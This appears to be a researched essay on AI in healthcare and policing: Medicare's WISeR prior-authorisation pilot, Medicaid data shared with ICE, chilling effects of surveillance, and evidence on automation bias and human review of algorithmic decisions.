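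In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages of records in October, including letters in which CMS complained to four of its six contractors. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter had sent no decision letters. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete ones, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. Innovaccer's online portal was still not working a month after it should have opened.

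Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. Hanson notes that the letters can be read as evidence that oversight was working, since CMS set deadlines and threatened to withhold pay. The letters don't show that any patient lost necessary care.

### CMS's defence and the auditors' ruling

CMS says that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers and asks only for documents that doctors already had to keep. Mehmet Oz, who leads the agency, said in December 2025 that the purpose was to give patients the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". Unnecessary operations can indeed injure patients as well as waste money. Abe Sutton, who directs the part of CMS that runs the pilot, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care", but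 evidence from the first months indicates that it did delay some appropriate care.

In May 2026 GAO ruled that, before the WISeR pilot began, CMS should have sent Congress the notice that launched it. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that taking part was voluntary. GAO replied that companies could choose whether to become contractors, but doctors in the six states could not avoid review. It also found that the notice in effect transferred decisions to the contractors, because the companies that process the claims must follow the contractors' answers. The ruling concerned legal procedure, so GAO did not assess the AI, and it said the effect on coverage was still unclear.

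Congress has not stopped the pilot. A House committee voted in June to defund it, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. Hanson reports that it continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, CMS still plans to expand the pilot and wants to add a "gold card" that would exempt doctors with a good record.

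### The first evaluation

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent evaluation in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. This comparison is valid only if the two groups of states would have followed the same trend without the launch.

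Over six months, spinal injections fell by 15 per cent and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports an average of 109.6 fewer injections a month per pilot state in the database. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall significantly, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the reductions.

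According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the reduction in injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, while the reduction in other services shrank from 21 to 18 per cent. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, in which case the extra paperwork may change little about who gets care.

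Waiting could explain part of the early fall in injections. Suppose half of all patients wait four extra weeks for an injection and nobody is refused one. In the first 13-week quarter, about 15 per cent fewer patients (half of 4/13) would receive an injection. The second quarter would show no reduction, because patients delayed from March would replace those delayed until July. A real queue would be less regular, but the first quarter's figure is still a poor guide to how much treatment the pilot prevents in the long run.

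Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care "was wasteful or necessary". Her data cover the number of treatments, not patients' pain or recovery. The pilot saved money either way, but if most of the missing injections would have helped, it did so by leaving people in pain rather than by sparing them useless treatment.

### What the AI is to blame for

Most of WISeR's known failures would have occurred without AI, although opponents often blame AI for them. Curry had to make a second trip because approval was required, and he would have had to make it even if a clerk had read the request. *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, an article by health economists in The Independent, cites earlier studies which found that people get fewer services when insurers require prior authorisation. The payment rule would also give a company that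 employed only human reviewers an incentive to deny requests.

The late portal and the missing letters came from a rushed launch. CMS announced the pilot only about six months before it began. A month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. A year of preparation might have prevented much of this.

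The AI would be at fault if it misread records or treated some groups of patients worse, and clinicians then signed off on its mistakes. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy and bias, but its list of the documents released so far includes rules for auditing the contractors and no test results. Nobody outside CMS and the companies can therefore tell whether the software is better or worse than a human reviewer. A clinician's signature is weak evidence that a decision is sound until somebody measures how often clinicians reject the software's recommendations (see the section on human review and legal limits).

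The JAMA study can't answer this question either, because every pilot state received the approval requirement and the AI together. CMS could find out by randomly assigning some requests to software and clinicians together and others to clinicians alone, with the same payment rule for both. It could then compare delays, wrong refusals and patients' health.

### Which decisions to automate

The case for automation is strongest in finding disease, where software can rank images for radiologists and doctors can later check whether the software was right. Automated treatment advice also looks useful if a clinician remains free to reject it. Automatically renewing a familiar prescription is reasonable to try under close checking, but choosing a new treatment is much harder to automate because it depends partly on what the patient values.

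The evidence supports automating, at most, the approval of payment for treatment. A wrong approval usually wastes money and sometimes exposes a patient to a useless procedure, but a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to walk during an appeal. Software that approved clear cases in seconds would also give clinicians more time for the doubtful ones, provided the contractor did not earn more by refusing them.

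No published trial appears to have tested a single system that makes all three decisions, but such a system could have advantages. Much of the trouble in WISeR came from moving documents between a clinic, a contractor and a claims office. A system that had already read the scan and recommended the injection could have approved payment at once, and Curry would have stayed at home until his appointment.

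But a combined system could also save money in ways that patients would not notice if its objective included cost. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 100 of them have cancer. The software finds 80 of the cancers at one setting and 70 at a stricter one. If early treatment costs $20,000 per patient, the stricter setting saves $200,000 this year. The ten additional women whose cancers it misses receive a clear result instead of a refusal, so they have nothing to appeal. A doctor who felt a lump could ask for another scan, but the same system would decide whether to pay for it.

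## How people behave when watched, and when police can see health records

Screening software can find cancer only in women who come to be screened. If patients believe that the police may read their files, some may stay away, and others may come but lie about their symptoms. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful acts because they are, or may be, watched. Larry Ellison predicted that constant recording would put citizens on their best behaviour, but people who stop shoplifting because of the cameras may also avoid political arguments, visits to a clinic, and the spontaneous acts that Arendt valued.

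Being watched can improve behaviour, but the evidence from experiments with pictures of eyes is mixed. In 2006 Melissa Bateson and colleagues published a study of an honesty box for drinks in a university coffee room. They put a picture of eyes above the price list in some weeks and a picture of flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much per litre of milk in the weeks with eyes. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined more than 20 later experiments and found that such pictures did not make people more generous. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of police cameras, because a picture of eyes can't lead to an arrest.

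### Acts that leave no record

When someone decides not to read about explosives or not to see a doctor, the decision leaves no record for researchers to count. They can look for a fall in how often people do these things, but that also changes for other reasons. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits a month, 100 of them by immigrants, and fear prevents a fifth of the immigrants' visits. The total falls by 20, but it would often vary by 30 in either direction by chance, so the clinic's manager would probably not notice the drop.

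Researchers can also ask people what they have stopped doing, but frightened people may not answer honestly, and angry people may exaggerate. Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly choose which participants to remind of surveillance. But experiments usually test low-stakes choices, such as whether to comment on a made-up post.

### Reading and speaking

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet and telephone data on a huge scale. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the disclosures as a natural experiment. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", from January 2012 to August 2014. He then fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. A sudden drop between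 the lines would suggest an immediate effect, and a change in slope would suggest a lasting one.

Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and that a rising trend became a falling one. Other groups of articles did not show the same pattern, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading is an unlikely explanation. However, the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013. If it sent many people to articles about terrorism, some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

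Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. They asked people to rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the American government. After the disclosures, searches for the terms rated riskier fell by a few per cent relative to the others. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms, including some about health.

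In 2015, however, Sören Preibusch reported that the disclosures had produced only a brief rise in interest in privacy, and that most internet users soon behaved as before. This is consistent with Penney's result, because avoiding an article takes no effort, unlike installing privacy software. Together, the two findings suggest that people who feel watched are more likely to avoid a subject than to protect themselves.

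In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State, after reminding some of them that the government might monitor what they did online. The reminder on its own did not make people less willing to comment on the post or share it. It had that effect mainly on participants who thought surveillance was justified and believed that most Americans disagreed with them. Surveillance may therefore silence some of the people who approve of it, but this finding rests on one subgroup of a small sample and needs to be replicated. In 2019 Stoycheff and colleagues reported that surveillance reduced people's stated willingness to do illegal things online and also to take part in lawful politics, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

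In October 2025 three American trade unions sued the federal government over its monitoring of immigrants' social media. They said that over 60 per cent of surveyed United Auto Workers members who knew about the programme had changed what they did online. That figure may overstate the effect, because members with something to fear were probably more likely to answer, and the unions wanted to show harm.

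### Life under heavy surveillance

Most of these studies concern people in democracies who faced little real danger. In 2024 Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues published interviews with activists, journalists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where being watched can lead to arrest or violence. Interviewees described censoring themselves, avoiding meetings and no longer trusting colleagues, who might be informers. Their accounts show that fear can break up groups as well as silence individuals, but interviews can't measure how common such fear is, and people who had given up politics completely were the hardest to find.

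The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited more informers in some districts than in others. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch used this difference to study the lasting effects of surveillance, comparing otherwise similar neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Even after reunification, when the Stasi no longer existed, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less.

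In a 2023 article, Martin Beraja and colleagues used the weather to estimate protests in China that never took place. Good weather usually brings more people onto the streets, but it brought fewer in places where the police had bought more facial recognition software. The software seems to have reduced unrest, but the researchers could not tell how much of the reduction came from people staying at home out of fear and how much came from the police stopping them from gathering.

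### Medicaid records and immigration police

Avoiding a doctor can be fatal, a risk that participants in an experiment with a Facebook post do not face. The United States recently provided the clearest case of a democracy using ordinary health records for enforcement. The federal government and the states run Medicaid jointly, and its national databases hold personal records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

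Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police, had promised since at least 2013 not to use these records to find people to deport. CMS, the agency that runs Medicaid and Medicare, had told patients that it used their information only to run its health programmes. In June 2025 CMS began giving patients' data to ICE anyway, and in July the agencies signed an agreement. ICE mainly wanted the current addresses of people living in the country unlawfully. But Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to all information about all Medicaid patients, including citizens.

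Twenty states sued over the sharing of Medicaid data with the immigration authorities. The government argued mainly that Congress had already authorised the sharing, because an immigration statute requires federal agencies to make records of foreigners' identity and location available to those authorities. Judge Chhabria largely accepted this, and saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in the immigration authorities obtaining data from a health agency. WTTW News' *Judge Orders RFK Jr.’s Health Department to Stop Sharing Medicaid Data* (2025) noted that a judge in another case had refused in May to stop the tax service from giving ICE immigrants' data.

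In August, Chhabria nevertheless stopped the use of the 20 states' data for immigration enforcement because of how the agencies had made the change. American law forbids agencies to reverse a policy arbitrarily, especially one that people have relied on. He found no sign that the agencies had considered the disruption to Medicaid, or whether addresses alone would be enough. The agencies could try again after making the decision properly.

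In a footnote, Chhabria doubted that CMS could have kept its old policy if the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had objected. Patients had thus been relying on a promise that the government could withdraw at any time. In Pettit's terms, they were dominated even in the years when ICE left their records alone.

### The December limits

The agencies finished a new decision-making process in November 2025, and on 29 December Chhabria allowed part of the sharing. CMS could give ICE six kinds of information: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data* reports that he barred everything else because the new policies were "totally unclear" about what other information would be shared. For the states in the lawsuit, which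 by then included Wisconsin and Kentucky (through its governor), CMS could share data only on people living in the country unlawfully. If it could not separate their data from other people's, it could not share any of the data.

*Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026) points out that people living in the country unlawfully mostly can't join Medicaid, although every state must offer them emergency cover for lifesaving treatment. Some states also pay for fuller cover. An unlawful immigrant's address may therefore be in the records only because he once went to an emergency room with a heart attack. ICE would then be using that visit to find him, even if it saw only his address and no medical details.

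### Data shared beyond the limits

CMS broke the limits within days after they took effect. On 7 January 2026 it gave ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

The states spent weeks trying to find out whose data ICE had received. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the government's replies. When the states asked the government to confirm that lawful residents' data was safe, its lawyers answered in February that "even a green card holder could be removed" after committing a crime. They also said ICE was still working out how the court's wording applied to less obvious cases. In February and again in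 March, they said nobody had loaded the data into ICE's enforcement databases or used it in an operation. ICE then offered to delete it.

*Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reported that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to stop using the states' data until the judge, Chhabria, clarified his order. Chhabria warned that officials could not use the information if they could not be careful enough with it. In late May he paused the sharing.

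More errors came to light in July. CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the same forbidden dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted that copy, searched more widely the next day, and found that half a dozen users still had the January file. An ICE official admitted that the agency could not be sure of finding every version. The states' lawyers also revealed that ICE had shared the January file with Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had since been purged on the government's instructions, and that its customers control their own data.

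Copies of a file can survive even when everyone means to delete them. If six people each have a copy, and each has a 95 per cent chance of deleting it completely, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one copy survives. A court that orders deletion can't easily check that it has happened.

Palantir also makes ELITE, an app that shows ICE officers the addresses of people they may be able to deport. In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media described a user guide to the app, which puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each one, and gives a confidence score for the person's address. The guide listed the health department among the sources of addresses. If a score of 80 meant an 80 per cent chance that the address was right, officers who visited 100 such addresses would go to the wrong home about 20 times. The map can also show officers where many targets live close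 together, so the system can influence which neighbourhoods they visit as well as which homes.

This does not prove that officers used the January file in ELITE, and the government has said that it used none of the improperly shared data for law enforcement. The legal dispute is partly about who counts as lawfully present, and honest officials could disagree about that. But the Minnesota dataset included records of citizens, whose lawful presence is clear.

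### Court decisions since July 2026

On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas. The government had asked for data on nearly everyone without permanent status. He was also sceptical about giving ICE data on two groups with temporary protection from deportation: people who arrived as children, and people from countries the government considers unsafe. "They are here lawfully," he said, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* in Becker's, a hospital trade publication. He did not rule on those groups, and told both sides to agree on the order's scope (Lotshaw, 2026, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

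States that challenged a similar policy in Washington did worse. The federal government had decided to let Homeland Security see records from Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gives cash to poor families with children. On 28 September Judge James Boasberg refused to block the policy while the case continued. The states had argued that immigrant families would leave the programme out of fear. Boasberg found this plausible, but he said the court could not "rest on its own intuitions", according to RedState's *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access* (2026). The states had supplied predictions from officials, but no statements from recipients who intended to leave and no useful statistics. He did not decide whether the policy was lawful. A New York judge also declined to block the sharing of aid recipients' data, because the charities that sued had not shown irreparable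 harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

The difficulty of counting acts that did not happen therefore matters in court. In the Medicaid case, Chhabria accepted evidence from state officials and healthcare providers about patients who had already left the programme or stopped seeking care, whereas Boasberg had only forecasts. A rule that requires proof of harm before a court will act favours whoever changes the policy first, because proof can exist only after people have stayed away. A recipient who signed a statement saying that she feared ICE would also reveal her whereabouts to the government.

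### Health codes in Henan

ICE used health records to look for people. Officials in the Chinese province of Henan used a health system to control where people could go, which is closer to what a single controller of both services could do. During the Covid pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to take a train or enter a building. A red code meant they might be infected and had to quarantine.

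In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' deposits. In June, depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many found that their Covid health codes had turned red, although they were not infected and had not been near anyone who was. Some who had never left home got a red code after scanning a Zhengzhou code that other depositors had sent them.

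The city's investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had entered Zhengzhou and 871, about two-thirds, had not. The city punished five officials whom the investigators blamed for the decision. People with access to the software had entered a false result; the software itself had made no medical mistake. Every station and building then enforced that result automatically, so nobody needed to arrest the depositors or persuade police officers to do it.

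The red codes delayed the protest but did not end it. About 1,000 depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch on 10 July, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities then began to repay the smaller accounts. The public anger, national press coverage and punishments show that even an authoritarian government may have to answer for such an abuse when it becomes obvious. If officials had turned only the ten main organisers' codes red, the abuse would have been less obvious and might have succeeded.

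### Health data and homicide prediction in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Justice has studied whether it could use records to predict who will kill. The campaign group Statewatch published documents about the project in April 2025, after making freedom of information requests. The ministry first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project used records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including data from Greater Manchester Police.

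A data-sharing agreement for the project listed "health markers" that officials expected to have significant predictive power, including mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. Statewatch concluded that the project also covered people without convictions, such as victims of domestic violence. The ministry denied this and said it was using existing prison, probation and police data on convicted offenders, only for research into the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence.

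Both accounts could be partly right about health. Prisons treat addiction and watch for suicide, so the ministry could have obtained this kind of information without the NHS. A man who told a prison nurse about his depression could hardly have expected his answer to help build a forecast of murder. The ministry can reasonably reply that probation officers already assess which people are dangerous, and that a better assessment could save lives. But killings are rare even among offenders, so most of the people such a forecast ranked as dangerous would probably never kill anyone. Facial recognition has the same base-rate problem.

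The NHS has helped the Home Office to trace immigrants. In the first 11 months of 2016 the Home Office made 8,127 requests for patients' details, such as their last known address, and used them to trace 5,854 people. MPs on the Health Committee objected that the practice would frighten patients away, and in May 2018 the government agreed to limit it to tracing serious criminals. The MPs obtained this restriction without having to prove how many patients had stayed away.

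### Evidence that people avoid care

The best measurements come from Secure Communities, an earlier American programme that began connecting police records to immigration records in 2008. The federal government checked the fingerprints of everyone whom local police arrested. Because counties joined at different times, Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang could compare places that had joined with places that had not. They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to enrol for food aid and for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Enrolment fell most where families included non-citizens and where people most feared deportation, and fell less in cities that limited cooperation with ICE.

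The people in that study were citizens, whom ICE could not deport, so they apparently gave up help to protect relatives or neighbours. Tara Watson similarly found in 2014 that when federal enforcement increased, non-citizens' children were less likely to be on Medicaid, even when the children were citizens.

Using two large American surveys, the sociologist Sarah Brayne found that people who had been stopped by police, arrested or jailed were more likely than similar people to go without medical care they needed. They also avoided banks and formal jobs, but not churches or volunteer groups, which keep few records. Poverty or general distrust would probably have kept them away from those too, so Brayne concluded that they were avoiding records. She could not rule out every other difference between the groups as the cause.

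From 1989 a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, tested some pregnant women for cocaine and reported positive results to the police, who arrested 30 women. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the hospital could not do this without a warrant or the women's consent. The policy was meant to protect babies, but Laura Faherty and colleagues found in 2019 that the odds of a baby being born with drug withdrawal were about a third higher after states began to punish drug use in pregnancy. Frightened women may have avoided antenatal care and addiction treatment, although states with worsening drug problems may also have been more likely to pass such laws.

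A large fall in spending can be just as hard to interpret. Since 2023 Florida has required hospitals that accept Medicaid to ask patients about their immigration status, although patients may decline to answer. Politico reported in 2024 that the state's emergency Medicaid spending on unlawful immigrants had fallen by 54 per cent. Some patients may have stayed at home, but others may have moved out of Florida, or refused to apply for cover and not paid the hospital's bill.

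Researchers have measured fear of immigration enforcement since 2025 more clearly in schools than in clinics. Thomas Dee compared daily attendance in five school districts in California's Central Valley with earlier years, and found that absences rose by 22 per cent when immigration raids began nearby in January 2025, even though the children had a right to attend. But the raids themselves were frightening, so the figure doesn't show what effect data sharing alone would have.

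The evidence about Medicaid is still mostly reports from clinics and officials. In their declarations, the states described immigrants leaving the programme and using less emergency and preventive care. In a 2025 survey by KFF and The New York Times, some immigrants reported avoiding care because they were worried about their status. These accounts are probably right about the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to estimate its size, because doctors hear only from patients who come in or telephone, and an anxious patient may cancel for several reasons.

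From August 2025 until early January 2026, the court forbade ICE to use data from the states that had sued, but not data from other states. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the enrolment of citizen children in immigrant families in the two groups of states. The comparison would be imperfect, because the states that sued tend to offer immigrants more generous cover, and frightened parents may not know which court order applies where they live.

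If people do avoid care, an optimising system could treat the fall in diagnoses as an improvement in health. Suppose 1,000 people in a city have an infectious disease and doctors diagnose 900 of them. The police then gain access to the records, and the next year 1,100 people have the disease but only 700 see a doctor and are diagnosed. Recorded cases have fallen by 22 per cent, while actual cases have risen by 10 per cent. The system would also have spent less on treatment, so its score would improve if it were based on recorded cases and cost.

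### Public support for surveillance

Many people accept surveillance when they think it will make them safer. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2021, 46 per cent thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that about 70 per cent of the public thought the police should be able to use facial recognition in criminal investigations. More than half wanted the government to restrict how the police used it.

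Supporters are entitled to weigh these views against the studies of fear. If a camera makes most residents feel freer to walk home at night, counting only the few whom it discourages from a meeting would be misleading. But an average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 95 per cent of a town's residents would accept a system and give it no further thought, while the other 5 per cent, mostly immigrants, would stop seeing a doctor because of it. A poll would accurately show overwhelming approval.

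Support also depends on what people know. In 2018 Genia Kostka surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese internet users and found that about 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, which rate people or firms on their behaviour. When Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao later told some Chinese students that the authorities could use the systems to repress dissent, those students were less supportive than students who had not been told.

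Polls in heavily watched countries may also overstate approval, because people may be afraid to say they disapprove. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. One group sees three harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Another group does the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer to it. Using this method, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues estimated in 2024 that between 50 and 70 per cent of Chinese people supported the Communist Party, compared with over 90 per cent who said they did when asked directly.

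Few of these surveys asked about health records, and approval of a street camera is weak evidence that people would let the police see their prescriptions. There is some evidence of how people act, as well as what they say, from 2021, when the British government planned to collect patient records from every family doctor in England for research and planning, not policing. In June more than a million people used their right to opt out of sharing health data, and ministers postponed the scheme. Even then, only about one patient in 20 had opted out, so most either trusted the plan, did not care, or had not heard of it. A combined system could not offer everyone the same choice, because the people the police most wanted to find would be the first to opt out. Without that choice, they could keep information from the police only by not telling a doctor.

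## Whether human review and legal limits protect freedom

Many people who reject full automation would keep the software if a person approved each decision, the police and hospitals held separate databases, and anyone harmed could appeal to an outside body. Patients would have less reason to hide things from a doctor if the police could not open their files. This position is attractive because most of the promised gains don't depend on giving up any of these protections. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, software helped to find more cancers while radiologists still read every mammogram.

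British police leaders say in their covenant on AI that the technology should support human judgement rather than replace it. But the University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026) warns that this approach can backfire if officers treat AI recommendations as objective truth.

### When a reviewer improves on the software

Human reviewers reduce errors only if they are right more often than the software in the cases where they change its decision. Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers change 150. If 60 changes correct a mistake and 90 reverse a correct decision, the number of errors rises to 130, even though the reviewers caught most of the software's mistakes. If 90 changes are right and 60 are wrong, it falls to 70.

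This condition is easier to meet when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose arresting an innocent person is five times as bad as missing a burglar, and an officer can cancel face matches but not add them. Cancelling a false match gains 5 and cancelling a true one loses 1, so the officer does more good than harm if more than one in six of the cancelled matches are false.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. A risk score produced a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases, releasing many defendants recommended for detention and detaining some recommended for release.

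A judge may override the score only because she prefers to jail fewer people, and that preference is not a measure of her skill. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 85 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 85 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. The judge had jailed some of those 85, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

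On average, the overrides led to 24 more people missing court or being arrested again for every 1,000 released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random choice. In a survey, the 10 per cent who beat the score put more weight on things it left out, such as mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

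A court could not easily limit overrides to the better judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. But the study doesn't show that review must fail. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A man who had missed court while nursing his mother would have had little chance to explain that. The study also didn't count being heard as a benefit.

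*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little. Public pressure therefore did not make judges better at using the score. Blame may also explain why, in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. A judge who follows a recommendation may be blamed less if the defendant reoffends.

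### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. A reviewer may act on bad advice, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly. The experiment measures how strongly wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it used far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, so it does not measure how often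 this would happen in practice.

Researchers often measure the influence of advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the software estimates 60 and she settles on 50, she has given the software's estimate a weight of 0.5. Ignoring it would give 0 and adopting it would give 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a related method with 28 pathology experts, who judged 20 images alone and then again with AI at least two weeks later. The software's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. Accuracy improved overall, but experts gave up a correct answer for the software's wrong one at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these switches more common,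 but it made the resulting errors larger.

Other research is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted only 12 in which adopting its error did harm. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The evidence was much weaker for experts doing their own kind of work than for paid online workers judging, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. Expertise and a reason to care seem to help but do not protect completely, since the Pakistani doctors whose scores fell when researchers planted errors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI.

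Officials who do not defer to the software can still be a poor check on it if they share its prejudices. *‘Just like I thought’*, a study of Dutch police officers, found that they trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. In another experiment, summarised in *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants rejected advice when evidence contradicted it but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes.

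Choosing better reviewers might have prevented the arrest of Alvi Choudhury. Thames Valley Police has about 40 "super recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces. Mike Neville, a former detective who trains them, told the New Statesman that nobody consulted them before the arrest. In six early London trials of live facial recognition, evaluated by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray in 2019, the software produced 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They accepted the other 22 matches and stopped those people, but 14 were the wrong person. The software has improved greatly since then.

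### How time per case affects review

A reviewer needs time to find a mistake. Suppose a team has 3,600 minutes a day, and the chance of spotting an error after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/5)

On a day with 360 cases, the team can spend ten minutes on each and catches 86 per cent of errors. On a day with 3,600, it has one minute for each and catches 18 per cent. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the team misses about 2 errors on the first day and 147 on the second. The formula behind these figures is invented, but a government that cuts staff because software has made decisions cheap would face this problem.

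The team could catch more errors on the busy day by spending ten minutes on each of the 360 cases where the software's confidence was lowest. If those cases contained half of the 180 errors, the team would catch about 78 instead of 33. But nobody would review the errors the software made with high confidence.

Clinicians can sign off decisions after very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 refused claims. Cigna said the process was a routine check to speed up payment. WISeR's clinicians may be far more careful, but their signatures alone are not evidence of careful review.

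Reviewing also becomes harder as software improves and its errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct recommendations may likewise stop expecting a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

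Better design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received chatbot advice that was wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Explanations are less dependable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent, and that adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

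Another approach is to hide the software's answer at first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people shown a model's answers to difficult questions adopted the wrong ones more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered parts of the questions without seeing the model's answers. A doctor could record her own diagnosis before seeing the software's, but this would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

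### Green's criticism of oversight rules

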